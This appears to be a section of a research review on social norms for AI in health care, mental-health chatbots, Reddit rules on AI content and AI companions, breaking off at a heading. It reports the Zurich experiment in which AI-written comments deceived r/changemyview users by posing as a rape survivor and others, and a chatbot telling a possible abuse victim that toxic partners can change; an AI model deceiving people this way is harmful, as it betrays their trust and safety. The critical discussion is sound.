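*Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 335 American health professionals about who should regulate LLMs in healthcare. Respondents could choose several answers, and 65% chose professional medical associations, 60% hospitals and other healthcare organisations, 52% government agencies and 29% technology companies. As for how to regulate, 88% supported guidelines from professional organisations, 60% supported government-enforced rules and 20% supported self-regulation by companies. Two thirds had no confidence at all in existing oversight.

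These professionals clearly didn't want companies to regulate themselves. Their preference for professional associations over hospitals is much less certain, because the gap is five points and most respondents seem to have chosen more than one body. Most respondents were also physicians, so they may have favoured the organisations that represent them.

The sample is a bigger problem. The researchers emailed 22,918 people on the mailing list of a healthcare innovation centre in Boston, and 1.46% completed the survey. The survey ran in January and February 2025, when the models were much less capable than they are now. Rao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and unrepresentative.

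The survey also asked where LLMs would be most useful. Searching the medical literature came first (73%), then support for clinical decisions (57%), answering patients' questions (55%), insurance approvals (53%), billing (49%) and monitoring patients' health (34%). These answers are weak support for the pattern of early use for lower-risk tasks that Rao and colleagues describe, because they concern usefulness rather than use, and decision support, which ranked second, is not low-risk. The survey's question about use combined people who used LLMs with people who were only considering it.

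Respondents didn't say which tasks need closer supervision, so the survey isn't evidence that professionals want different levels of review for billing and diagnosis. Rao and colleagues suggest dividing uses into tiers by risk, having clinicians oversee every output, testing each task before deployment and noting AI's involvement in the record. They say these ideas fit the respondents' stated preferences but remain untested. Like most research on oversight, the survey measured attitudes, and it did not ask respondents what they thought their colleagues did or expected.

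### Whether a human check works

Patients tend to want a clinician to check what AI produces, as the Australian survey of AI summaries found, and to hold the clinician responsible for it. When Lawrence and colleagues asked patients who would be responsible for a medical error linked to an AI scribe, 64% named physicians, 24% the vendor and 11% the hospital. For a data breach, 77% named the vendor. Clinicians agreed that they had the final say over the note, but were more inclined than patients to share responsibility with hospitals and vendors.

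A doctor can accept this responsibility and still find it hard to fulfil. All 17 of the Toronto doctors described correcting their scribes' notes. One scribe left out a patient's metastatic cancer because neither the patient nor the doctor had needed to mention it aloud. Another turned a passing remark about heartburn into the main diagnosis. Current scribes may make fewer such mistakes, but better transcription alone won't capture what nobody says. Doctors who corrected notes at the end of the day also had to remember what the patient had said, and five reported that they remembered less when they hadn't taken the notes themselves. One doctor found an unfamiliar detail in a note and couldn't tell whether she had missed it in the conversation or the scribe had invented it.

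AI-drafted replies are easier to check because clinicians can compare them with the patient's message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they sent. This behaviour suggests that clinicians in the early pilots were reading the drafts, but they may not continue to do so when the drafts improve and rarely need changes.

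*Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* sets a stricter standard for human review than including a clinician in the process. The clinician needs enough information to understand the output, an opportunity to step in, and the power to change or reverse the result. A doctor who has to approve forty messages in one morning might not meet this standard, even if each message carries a notice that the doctor reviewed it.

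### The limits people set for mental health support

When people use a chatbot for their mental health, no clinician checks its answers, and they have to set their own rules. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK about this for roughly an hour each. All had used LLMs for support and reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder.

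Participants found LLMs acceptable for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, often because no one else was available. One woman turned to ChatGPT during a family conflict after hearing that she might wait four months for professional help. Others wanted to set their own pace, or to avoid burdening a friend or a sick parent. They also set three kinds of limit:

- In a crisis, they would want a human. A teacher said that after something like the sudden death of a pupil, "ChatGPT is not the answer".
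- For complicated problems between people, several thought that an LLM would miss what a person would understand.
- For lasting emotional support, they preferred a therapist, who gets to know them, notices how they feel and can return to a painful subject at the right moment.

In the interviews, participants described their own behaviour and their personal rules about when to use an LLM. This did not establish a social norm, because they were mostly deciding what was right for themselves. The rule about crises was also partly a prediction, because the woman who said she would phone her doctor if she were actively suicidal was not in that situation at the time.

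The same woman saw that such rules could fail because someone who is suicidal may not realise it, so she wanted guidelines for chatbots. Participants generally preferred safeguards to a ban, which would have taken away support they valued. They wanted chatbots to direct people in crisis to human help, and one said it had been very helpful when ChatGPT told her to call her GP. But the value of a referral depends on the service it leads to, and long waits for human help were among the reasons people had turned to a chatbot.

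Several participants wanted to connect the chatbot with their professional care. One suggested that a therapist could recommend it and review the conversations, and another that it could pass on her thoughts so her therapist would know sooner how she was feeling. Such sharing might conflict with the privacy that drew others to chatbots. One man told ChatGPT things he had withheld from his therapist, because he knew it wouldn't judge him. He might be less open with a chatbot that reported to his therapist, so sharing would have to be the user's choice. Participants also wanted control over the chatbot's memory, with one asking to choose what it keeps.

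These users sometimes benefited from knowing that they were talking to a machine, but other evidence points to a drawback of disclosure. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which people found identical AI-written responses more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Disclosure may disappoint people who want sympathy, while making it easier for others to say things they are ashamed of.

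Purohit and Heuer's sample probably makes users look more careful than they are on average. Participants had to have used an LLM for mental health support in the past week, so the study missed people who had given up after a bad experience. Most participants also had experience of therapy to compare the LLM with. The researchers excluded people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and similar diagnoses, partly because episodes of losing touch with reality might make their accounts less reliable. That is defensible for an interview study, but a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users may be most dangerous to people prone to delusions. The limits these 20 participants set for themselves are not evidence of what would protect that group.

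## What studies find in online communities and AI companionship

The people in Purohit and Heuer's study had private rules about when to use a chatbot, so the researchers had to ask about them. Members of online communities, by contrast, write down many of their rules. Moderators post lists of what they forbid, remove posts and sometimes explain why, and members scold one another in public. Much of this stays online, where researchers can read it without having to ask for it.

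### What a forum's records show and leave out

Suppose the bereavement forum mentioned earlier has a posted rule against AI-written condolences. The rule is good evidence of a normative expectation, because it tells every member what the moderators expect, but it is not evidence that members comply. A removed post shows that somebody broke the rule and a moderator noticed. The argument that follows may show whether other members agree with the moderator, and it is often the only place where anyone gives reasons.

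To study such material, researchers choose a set of communities, collect their rules or posts with a program, and label them much as they would label interview transcripts. But most members of a large forum read without posting, so their views are missing, as are those of people who left in disgust. Removed posts usually disappear from public view, and researchers who collect the rest see mostly the conduct that moderators tolerated. Unwritten rules are the hardest to find. Members of the bereavement forum might be appalled by a machine-written condolence but have no rule against it because nobody has tried posting one.

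### Fifteen moderators explain their bans

Reddit is convenient for this research because it consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators set their own rules. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 of these moderators in the summer of 2023. They looked for communities that restricted AI-written content, starting with the largest.

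Ten of the moderators feared that AI would damage relations between members, nine complained about the quality of its writing, and eight said it made moderating harder. The concern about relations had little to do with the quality of the text. A moderator of r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, said of an AI-written post, "This is ChatGPT's view", and added that anyone who wanted to argue with ChatGPT could do so elsewhere.

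The moderators disagreed about how much help from AI is too much. One from r/AskHistorians would accept an answer that a historian had written in German and translated with ChatGPT, since the ideas were the historian's own. On r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, any use of AI leads to a ban. Members had argued that ChatGPT is a tool like a spellchecker, but the moderator rejected the comparison. A survey question about "AI-written posts" would therefore mean different things in these two communities.

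Some communities changed their rules on AI. r/CryptoCurrency at first let members use AI for part of a post if they disclosed it. Many didn't, as in the disclosure game between two doctors when there is no penalty for keeping quiet. Quality fell, and the community voted for a ban. On r/museum, protests against AI images led to a ban, which the moderators slowly relaxed until other users protested.

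Seven moderators said that members posted less AI content once there was a rule, though nobody has checked this independently. To enforce the rule, moderators look for repetitive phrasing, sudden changes in a member's style, or a painter nobody has heard of. Detection software wasn't much help, and one moderator found that it flagged every poem. Most moderators were nonetheless confident in their own judgement and seemed unaware that it might be biased. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which detection software wrongly flagged the writing of non-native English speakers. If moderators make the same mistake, a ban will most affect non-native speakers, whom some moderators wanted to allow to use AI.

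### Counting the rules

In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) studied how many communities restrict AI, which interviews with moderators who do so can't show. They collected the posted rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. There were too many to read, so two researchers labelled a sample of 100 by hand and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label the same ones. The agreement score was 0.7 at first. One mistake was counting a ban on bots as a rule about AI, although many bots are simple programs. The researchers added such cases to their instructions and tried new samples until the score reached 0.95.

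| Subreddits present in both years | July 2023 | November 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 227,737: any posted rules | 29.2% | 31.6% |
| All 227,737: a rule about AI | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Largest 1% (2,278): a rule about AI | 8.4% | 17.1% |

The 1.2% makes these rules look rarer than they are, because two thirds of the communities had posted no rules. Among those with rules, about 4% had one on AI. The figures also depend on how the rules are counted. For the interview study, the researchers had run a simple keyword search on what appears to be the same 2023 data, which put the share among the largest 1% of communities at 20%. That search probably also counted rules that merely contained a relevant word, and the two groups of communities may not match exactly.

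Rules on AI are much more common in some kinds of online communities than in others. Among communities with posted rules, about 20% of those about art had a rule on AI, compared with 17% of those about celebrities and 2% of those for social support. These figures are calculated from the published percentages.

People in support groups may object to AI even if their group has no rule about it. Lloyd and colleagues point out that moderators usually write a rule after an incident, so a rule is a sign that members once disagreed. A close-knit group may agree so fully that it never needs one. Their example is r/introverts, which has no AI rule but tells members that it cares about "authentic connections". The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require asking members of support groups, and the interviews were mostly with moderators of large communities on subjects such as news, history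 and games.

The researchers also used an LLM to label 4,458 individual rules. Of these, 55% banned AI content outright, 24% banned it with exceptions and 18% asked for disclosure, with some rules falling into more than one category. At least 43% of the rules gave none of the 11 reasons on the researchers' list, since the percentages for those reasons add up to 57. The most common reasons were low quality (13%), inauthenticity (12%) and low effort (11%), while less than 1% of rules cited inaccuracy.

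The label "inauthentic" should be interpreted carefully because it covers things people object to for different reasons, such as a doctored picture of an actress and a condolence that nobody felt. Nearly half of the AI rules in celebrity communities received this label, and most rules in those communities were about faked photographs.

Of the rules, 57% concerned images or art and under 7% mentioned text, whereas the interviews suggested that most rules would be about text and that accuracy would be a common reason for them. A rule such as "No AI" also leaves out the discussion that led to it. Fewer than 1% of rules gave AI's inhuman nature as a reason, although moderators worry about human contact.

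Both studies are now somewhat old. Models write much better than they did in 2023, so complaints about clumsy prose are probably less relevant. The objection that a member didn't write the post doesn't depend on quality and may well have lasted. Lloyd and colleagues report that in May 2025, Reddit's chief executive said unwanted AI content was the worry he heard most often from users and moderators. The share of communities with a rule could be much higher today than in November 2024.

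### Reading professional norms from r/medicine

Forum posts can also provide evidence of what a profession thinks. In *Clinician voices on ethics of LLM integration in healthcare*, Mirzaei (2024) analysed 3,049 posts and comments from r/medicine, a subreddit of more than 465,000 members who must display their role in healthcare. The posts date from November 2022 to November 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release.

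The analysis began with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. The researcher has to choose the number of groups, so Mirzaei's team tried different numbers and kept 20, which gave the most coherent groups. Three researchers then read some of the posts and separately named the topics. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.66. For example, one would write "Trustworthiness of AI" where another preferred a more specific name. They settled the differences by discussion, merged the topics into 14 themes, and sorted these into four domains: clinical uses, data and coding, fair access to care, and the relationship between people and the software.

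Some of the quoted posts state what clinicians think should happen. One clinician warns that emergency departments would need safeguards against relying too heavily on imperfect assessments. Another wants any LLM that reads medical images to be extensively validated first. Other posts are not about ethics, or not about LLMs. Under "Ethics of User Experience in LLM Healthcare Applications", the team quotes a clinician who calls AI a "false positive machine" but has used it only to detect blocked arteries and blood clots, which is a task for image-analysis software. A nurse's remark that software might one day write up her shift assessment appears under a theme about the ethics of care quality, although she seems only to be describing the possibility.

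Privacy and transparency were bound to turn up because the team searched for posts with keywords that included both terms, started from a ready-made list of themes about AI governance, and grouped the results with published ethical frameworks. The paper doesn't report how many people raised each theme, so a hospital can use it as a list of concerns but not to decide which matter most. Members also describe their own roles, so readers can't be sure that every member is a clinician.

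The team would have needed to look at the replies to find a norm. If a doctor admitted to pasting patient records into ChatGPT and twenty colleagues condemned it, that would be good evidence of a professional norm. A forum preserves such exchanges and votes, so it suits this question better than a survey of individual opinions. The topic model loses this advantage because it uses only the words.

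Studying forum posts also raises a question of consent. An ethics office decided that the r/medicine study did not involve human subjects, so the team didn't need the members' permission. The paper quotes their posts. In the Reddit interviews, moderators approved their quotations before publication, and some had their community's name removed.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

People sometimes discover how strongly they hold a norm when somebody breaks it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. The team wanted to measure whether the replies changed people's minds. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a news report,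 puts the total at over a thousand comments. In some of them, the AI posed as a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients, or a Black person opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

The forum does not allow undisclosed AI content. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators learned of the study only when the researchers notified them at its end, as planned, and then alerted the forum's 3.8 million users. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes the moderators calling the study "psychological manipulation". Reddit's top lawyer called it "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

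The moderators said they had helped more than a dozen academic teams, and they considered it acceptable that OpenAI had run a persuasion test on an offline archive of the forum. But they objected to an experiment on members who had not agreed to take part and didn't know they were arguing with a machine.

The researchers told the moderators that they had broken the forum's rule but that the subject was important enough to justify it. They added that a person had reviewed each comment before it went up. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating.

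Human review is a reasonable way to keep an AI from posting something abusive, but it doesn't help a member who confides in a fellow survivor and later learns that the survivor was invented. If anything, review makes the deception worse, because a person read the false story and approved it.

Two of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 came from this forum. Neither was very worried about AI at the time. One would accept a post that was "juiced up by ChatGPT" as long as enough of the words were the member's own, and one expected AI-assisted trolling to be manageable. The interviews do not seem to have covered academic teams running accounts with false life stories. Interviewers can easily miss part of a norm because people describe the breaches they can imagine.

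Evidence from a breach is hard to interpret because several things usually go wrong at once. The Zurich team used AI without saying so, experimented on people without consent, invented identities and ignored the forum's rules. The outcry doesn't show which of these mattered most, or whether the many members who said nothing were angry too. Researchers could use vignettes to find out, for example by describing the same experiment without the invented survivors.

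### Koko's AI-assisted peer support

Koko is a peer-support service on which people describe a problem anonymously and strangers write back. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Helpers could ask the model for a draft, then edit it or send it as it was. Morris wrote that these messages arrived faster than ones helpers had written alone, and that people rated them higher. Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris said it stopped working once people learned that a machine was involved, because simulated empathy feels empty.

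Critics asked whether people in distress had consented to an experiment and whether an ethics board had reviewed it. Morris replied that nobody had unknowingly chatted with GPT-3, that helpers had chosen whether to use it, and that everyone knew about the feature while it was live. This last claim seems to conflict with the first announcement, which said people learned about the machine later. A helper's choice to use AI drafts also doesn't establish that the recipient consented.

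The ratings resemble those in the healthcare experiments, where people liked AI's messages but rated them slightly lower when they knew AI had written them. Knowing the source may matter more in peer support. A patient writes to her doctor mainly for information, which is equally useful whoever drafted it. Someone who writes to a stranger on Koko may mostly want to know that another person has read the message and cares. If so, a machine's reply doesn't meet that need, even if it is better written. The evidence for this is thin because it rests on Morris's own description of the results.

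### Loyalty and secrecy with an AI companion

People with AI companions usually have no posted rule to point to when they feel wronged, unlike the members of r/changemyview, who could cite one that the researchers had broken. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* reports interviews with 25 Chinese-speaking users, most of whom described their relationship with a chatbot as romantic. One woman was role-playing a date with her companion when another character approached it, and the companion chatted happily with that character. She was hurt because she expected the loyalty she would expect of a human partner, but she also treated the lapse as a configuration error and blamed herself for having given the companion vague settings.

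Another woman had both a boyfriend and an AI partner. This confused her at first, but she decided there was nothing wrong with it because he gave her practical support and the AI gave her emotional support. Many others were still unsure whether human and AI relationships could coexist, and most had no clear idea what future a relationship with an AI could have. The interviewers asked specifically about moments of uncertainty, so the study can't show how many users have rules they are happy with.

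Couples seem to be working out rules for themselves. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with companions on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. One participant's husband had once asked for the AI relationship to end. The participant answered that it was a different kind of love and took nothing away from him. Another participant's wife didn't mind, because she liked how happy the companion made her spouse.

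Users are more certain about what outsiders think. A man interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) hid his relationship from family and friends because "They would think I am crazy". An interviewee of Lee and colleagues told their adult children that the chatbot was for business. These are normative expectations. The wife who didn't mind suggests that some users may expect more disapproval than they would meet, and they won't find out if they all keep quiet.

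### What users think they owe a companion

Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, an app designed for companionship, and interviewed 30 of them. Among Replika users, 28% believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. But in the interviews, even people who loved their Replika often stopped short of treating it as a person, a pattern the researchers call bounded personhood. One man who called himself married to his Replika said he was "not ready" to believe it had real thoughts and emotions.

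Some users felt obligations to their chatbots. One woman reasoned that she had a body and her Replika didn't, so it was up to her to back up their conversations every month. A student who doubted that ChatGPT was alive still hesitated to delete the app, because it would feel like "killing it". Other users used, or wanted to keep, powers that people don't have over a human partner. After a painful breakup with her Replika, one woman erased the conversation from its memory and carried on. Another user wanted to keep the right to turn Replika off.

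These are personal rules, and they contradict one another. Members of a particular community may agree more. Before Lee and colleagues ran their own survey, they asked moderators of several companion communities to review it. Questions about how humanlike a companion is raised concern because they might imply that AI is conscious, so the researchers removed them from the versions for two subreddits. Participants also reported that people who discuss signs of a companion's inner life on Reddit are often attacked for it. These communities therefore have a norm about what members may claim. Following it helped the researchers gain access but left them with less data on the subject that divides members. The final sample was also small, because only 43 of 502 responses passed checks for spam and quality.

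### May the company change the companion?

The company that runs an AI companion can change it overnight. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people used for companionship, with GPT-5. Lee and colleagues collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit with over 75,000 members. A third of the discussion was about model changes or ways of coping with them. The emotional tone, which the researchers measured from the words people used, had been improving slowly but began to worsen after GPT-5's release.

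The one-third share is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary year, since the researchers collected the posts within a few months of the update and deliberately included the highest-scoring ones. The change in tone is also hard to attribute to the update alone, because press attention and harassment by outsiders were growing in the same period and there was no comparison group. But people's own accounts also suggest that the update contributed. Survey respondents described companions that had been "censored" or "lobotomized", and participants complained that the company was not open about its updates.

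The wording of these complaints suggests that people thought OpenAI had done something wrong, not just sold them a worse product. Manoli and colleagues recount that OpenAI responded by temporarily restoring GPT-4o and working to make GPT-5 warmer. Replika's maker had also backed down in 2023, after users protested its removal of erotic role-play. People enforce norms through public blame, so these episodes look like enforcement. However, a company that backs down may only be trying to keep its customers, and may not accept a duty to consult them.

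Users tend to excuse the companion and blame the company. One woman had nightmares after her Replika produced a sexually violent message, yet she said the message was "not them" but programming the companion couldn't control. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people rated the company's influence on their relationship about as highly as the companion's, with no significant difference.

They disagree about who should have control instead. One woman in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* had created a shy, introverted friend whose tone became flirtatious after the platform changed its policies. She stopped using the app and said that she was "technically the only one with the right" to change his personality. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed would have denied that she had this right either. Out of respect, they let their companions choose their own names and were reluctant to give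 them instructions. A few people preferred GPT-5. One was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic", an improvement that would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the old model unchanged.

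## Turning findings into rules, product requirements and tests

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested, but the protests couldn't show that this was the right decision. Similarly, if a survey finds that most of a hospital's patients accept AI-drafted replies, the hospital still has to decide whether to send them and on what terms.

### From "most people accept this" to "this should be allowed"

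People often treat the survey as if it had already made the decision. Written out, their argument is:

1. Most patients accept AI-drafted replies that a doctor has checked.
2. A hospital may do whatever most of its patients accept.
3. Therefore, the hospital may send these replies.

A survey can support only line 1. Line 2 is a moral claim, and it is false as stated, because most patients might also accept a plan to sell a few other patients' records. A plausible weaker version is that patients' acceptance is a reason to allow something, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. Arguments for duties have the same gap. If most patients expect a notice about AI, the hospital has a reason to provide one, but that expectation alone doesn't oblige it to.

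Public judgement deserves some weight because patients know better than a software buyer what they would stop telling their doctor, and because they have a claim to a say in rules they must live under. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on writing principles for AI models, takes from the philosopher John Rawls the idea that such principles must be acceptable to everyone they govern. This standard is stricter than majority support, since a rule that 90% of patients like would fail if the other 10% could not reasonably accept it.

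Expectations can also create duties when people rely on them. Suppose a patient writes about her drinking because she believes only her doctor will read the message, and the hospital knows that patients believe this. The hospital should either tell her that software will process the message or not use software to process it. The hospital can learn from the survey what patients believe, but the duty would exist even if only a few of them believed this.

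A majority can accept a risk that falls on other people. If the drafting software often misreads messages from patients who write in a second language, and they make up 5% of patients, a 90% approval rate could include none of them. The hospital can reduce the problem by reporting results for each group and by letting patients opt out where this is easy to arrange, as it is for drafted replies. Group discussions can also reproduce the power relations of the wider society, as Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *CALMA*, where they had two groups work out criteria for judging a history-teaching chatbot. They suggest smaller sessions for people whom others might talk over.

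People may also accept a risk because they haven't heard of it. In the New York study of ambient scribes, far fewer patients consented after reading a longer description. Rare dangers are especially easy to miss. Bell and colleagues searched two collections of comments for safety-related words and found them in 2.5% of the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot reply to another, but in 10.7% of general statements about how AI should behave. Someone comparing two ordinary replies has little reason to think about overdoses. Researchers can explain the risks before they ask, though the explanation may steer the answers. They can also have clinicians and engineers estimate how often a drafted reply will miss an emergency, and have patients judge how long they would wait for a safer one.

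Some norms are unjust. In the public health focus groups reported in *It's a conversation, not a quiz* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a social worker mentioned religious beliefs that divorce is wrong and that women should tolerate abuse. A chatbot that deferred to such a norm would advise a woman to stay with a violent husband. Knowing about the norm is still useful, because a counsellor who ignores it may quickly lose her trust. Designers can therefore use the finding to shape how a chatbot talks to her without letting the norm determine what it recommends.

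The most cynical objection to consultation is that it often changes nothing, because the hospital has already bought the software. *NLP for Maternal Healthcare* (Antoniak, Naik et al., 2024) warns against using patients' voices as an "ethical veneer" on exploitative tools. To guard against this, a hospital can write down, before the survey, which answers would change its plans. If none would, it should tell patients that it is informing them rather than pretend to consult them.

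A few limits should hold whatever the survey finds. A message that describes chest pain should reach a person quickly, and no message should claim that a doctor has read it when nobody has. Some American state laws already set limits of this kind, which users' preferences can't override. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all 12 laws require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot.

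Somebody has to choose the limits, and experts may present their own preferences as safety requirements. The best protection against this is to keep the list of limits short, restrict it to serious harms and basic rights, and publish the reasons so that people can dispute them. Patients' views can add protections to this minimum, but even a majority cannot remove any of it.

### A worked example: AI-drafted replies at a hospital

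Several steps separate a survey result from a message on a patient's phone. The hospital turns the finding into a requirement, which states what must be true of the messages. It builds a control, meaning a software setting or staff procedure that makes this happen. Measurement shows whether the control works, and at a review people decide whether the requirement is still right. Here is how the chain might look for a hospital that sends AI-drafted replies, with invented numbers:

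| Step | Notice | Clinician review | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Patients want to know when AI explains their results | Patients want a clinician to check AI's text and answer for it | Patients want accurate replies, but nobody has asked how many errors they would accept |
| Requirement | Recipients can tell that AI drafted the reply | A named clinician reads every draft before it goes out | At most 1 in 1,000 sent replies contains a serious error |
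| Control | Software puts a notice at the top, and staff cannot delete it | The send button stays locked until the clinician has opened the patient's message and the draft, with no bulk approval | Messages about urgent symptoms go straight to a nurse, without a draft |
| Measurement | Ask 200 recipients who wrote the first draft | Plant errors in practice drafts and count how many clinicians catch | Clinicians audit a random sample of sent replies |
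| Review | Ask patients again after 12 months | Every three months, or when the model changes | Pause the system after any reply that delays urgent care |

The notice could read: "An AI system drafted this message. Dr Patel has read it, made any changes needed and is responsible for it. You can ask for replies written without AI." This wording stays true when the doctor changes nothing, and it avoids vague terms like "automated tools". If fewer than 180 of the 200 recipients can say who wrote the first draft, the hospital should reword the notice. Pew found wide support for disclosure, and the Duke experiment suggests that disclosure lowers satisfaction only slightly, but neither tested whether this hospital's patients understand this notice.

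Clinician review and the error limit depend on each other. If clinicians introduce no new errors, then

share of sent replies with a serious error = share of drafts with one × share of those errors that clinicians miss

Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians miss a fifth of these. Then 4 in 1,000 sent replies would contain a serious error (0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004), which is four times the limit. To meet the limit, the hospital needs software that makes serious errors in only 0.5% of drafts, or clinicians who miss only one error in twenty. The hospital should plant errors only in practice sessions, so that no patient could receive one.

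Nobody can derive the limit on serious errors from a survey. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. A sensible starting point is the rate of serious errors in replies that the same doctors write unaided. The hospital could treat this rate as the maximum, even if surveyed patients would accept more errors, and ask patients which errors they consider serious and whether they want a stricter limit.

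Checking such a low limit takes a large audit. If auditors find no serious errors in *n* randomly chosen replies, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need to read around 3,000 replies without finding a serious error. Finding none in 100 replies would rule out only rates above about 3%. The same calculation applies to each group of patients, so a small hospital may never be able to show that its replies are equally safe for people who write in a second language. It could offer these patients replies written without a language model by default.

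Before launch, the hospital should set a date for asking patients again, because its own notices will change what patients expect. It should repeat the original questions word for word and include people who have opted out. It should also decide beforehand how it will act on the answers. For instance, if fewer than half of patients still expect a notice on appointment reminders, the hospital could remove it from them. Clinician review would stay even if patients stopped asking for it, unless new evidence showed that replies were as safe without it.

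### From discussions to principles and questions

Antoniak and colleagues turned people's views into written principles for language technology in maternal health. They ran a workshop with 39 participants, many from community organisations and public health, and recruited 30 healthcare workers and 30 people who had recently given birth. Participants tried a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, discussed it or wrote comments, and chose the five values they thought most important. The researchers coded the comments, grouped the codes into themes, and drew on published research to write nine principles:

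| Theme | Principles, shortened |
| --- | --- |
| Context | Be aware of who holds power in the care team; know the politics of what you measure; learn from the traditions and communities of maternal health |
| Measurement | Aim for outcomes that support the whole person; protect all groups of people who give birth; keep empathy and human relationships |
| Values | Include the voices of people seeking care; put their autonomy at the centre; respect and support the sources of your data |

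Antoniak and colleagues give practical advice with each principle. Under autonomy, they say that clinicians should disclose tools that help to make clinical decisions and, where possible, get direct consent. They support this with a participant's remark that a user should know "what kind of information or advice it can and cannot give". She was asking for a tool to be clear about its limits, which is different from a doctor disclosing software that the patient never sees. Her remark alone doesn't support the advice, but the advice may still be right, since the researchers also point to a long history of disregard for women's choices in childbirth.

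Antoniak and colleagues also didn't adopt participants' views where they thought them too hopeful. People who had given birth were very positive about the chatbot, and one wished she'd had it for company during night feeds. The researchers weighed this against known risks and concluded that developers should be ready to abandon the technology if it has no clear benefits. This is a reasonable way to use a consultation, but the resulting principles are the researchers' judgement, informed by participants, so a hospital shouldn't present them as something patients agreed to.

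"Keep empathy" is also hard to test. Zhou and colleagues produced something closer to a checklist. They held 90-minute online sessions on vaccines, opioid addiction and intimate partner violence with ten health professionals and ten members of the public. Participants saw sample answers from AI systems and listed what could go wrong. The researchers grouped these concerns into 11 risks in four areas: individual behaviour, human care, the wider supply of information, and accountability for the technology. They then wrote questions for development teams to ask themselves.

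One sample question was whether a toxic partner can be nice for a long time. The AI replied that toxic relationships can change if both partners commit to it. Participants saw that the person asking might be in danger. One of the resulting questions is how a team will "identify and escalate situations that require intervention". A team could turn this into a requirement that the chatbot ask about safety and offer a helpline number, then test the chatbot with a hundred messages that hint at abuse without using the word.

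But a team can also answer the question badly and carry on. It can't use the taxonomy to decide whether to build the chatbot at all, because participants in the main exercise were asked only for negative consequences. Members of the public mentioned benefits anyway, such as help for people without health insurance.

### A test written by community members in India

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues involved the public in writing the test itself in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2026). They interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask chatbots and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen paid workers, all regular chatbot users, then wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Their questions include family and social pressures that exam-style tests leave out. In one example the researchers prepared as a guide, a woman can't speak freely to her gynaecologist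 because the doctor tells her mother everything.

Three models answered the questions, and 23 workers rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Two LLMs, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, also rated them, and both gave nearly every answer high marks. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human ratings. The second figure is lowered by how little the LLMs' scores varied, but GPT-4o also gave Sarvam-M the highest scores, while the human raters and Sarvam-M itself gave Qwen3 the highest. A hospital that uses an LLM to grade chatbots could therefore choose a different one than its patients would.

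The study also shows how a finding can be lost when it is turned into a test. The health organisations said that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, and should consider the user's family and social situation. The test allowed only one question and one answer, so a chatbot could not show that it could use the details it had asked for. The researchers reduced the advice to the four general criteria, which would suit a chatbot in any country, so the test keeps the community's knowledge mostly in its questions.

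The workers also did not represent everyone the organisations serve. They were between 19 and 36, and 14 of the 15 had studied beyond high school. They had no medical training and found accuracy hard to judge, and the researchers recommend separate criteria for experts. A high score on this test would show that young, educated speakers of these languages find the answers useful and believable, but not that the answers are medically safe.

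### Grounded Constitutional AI

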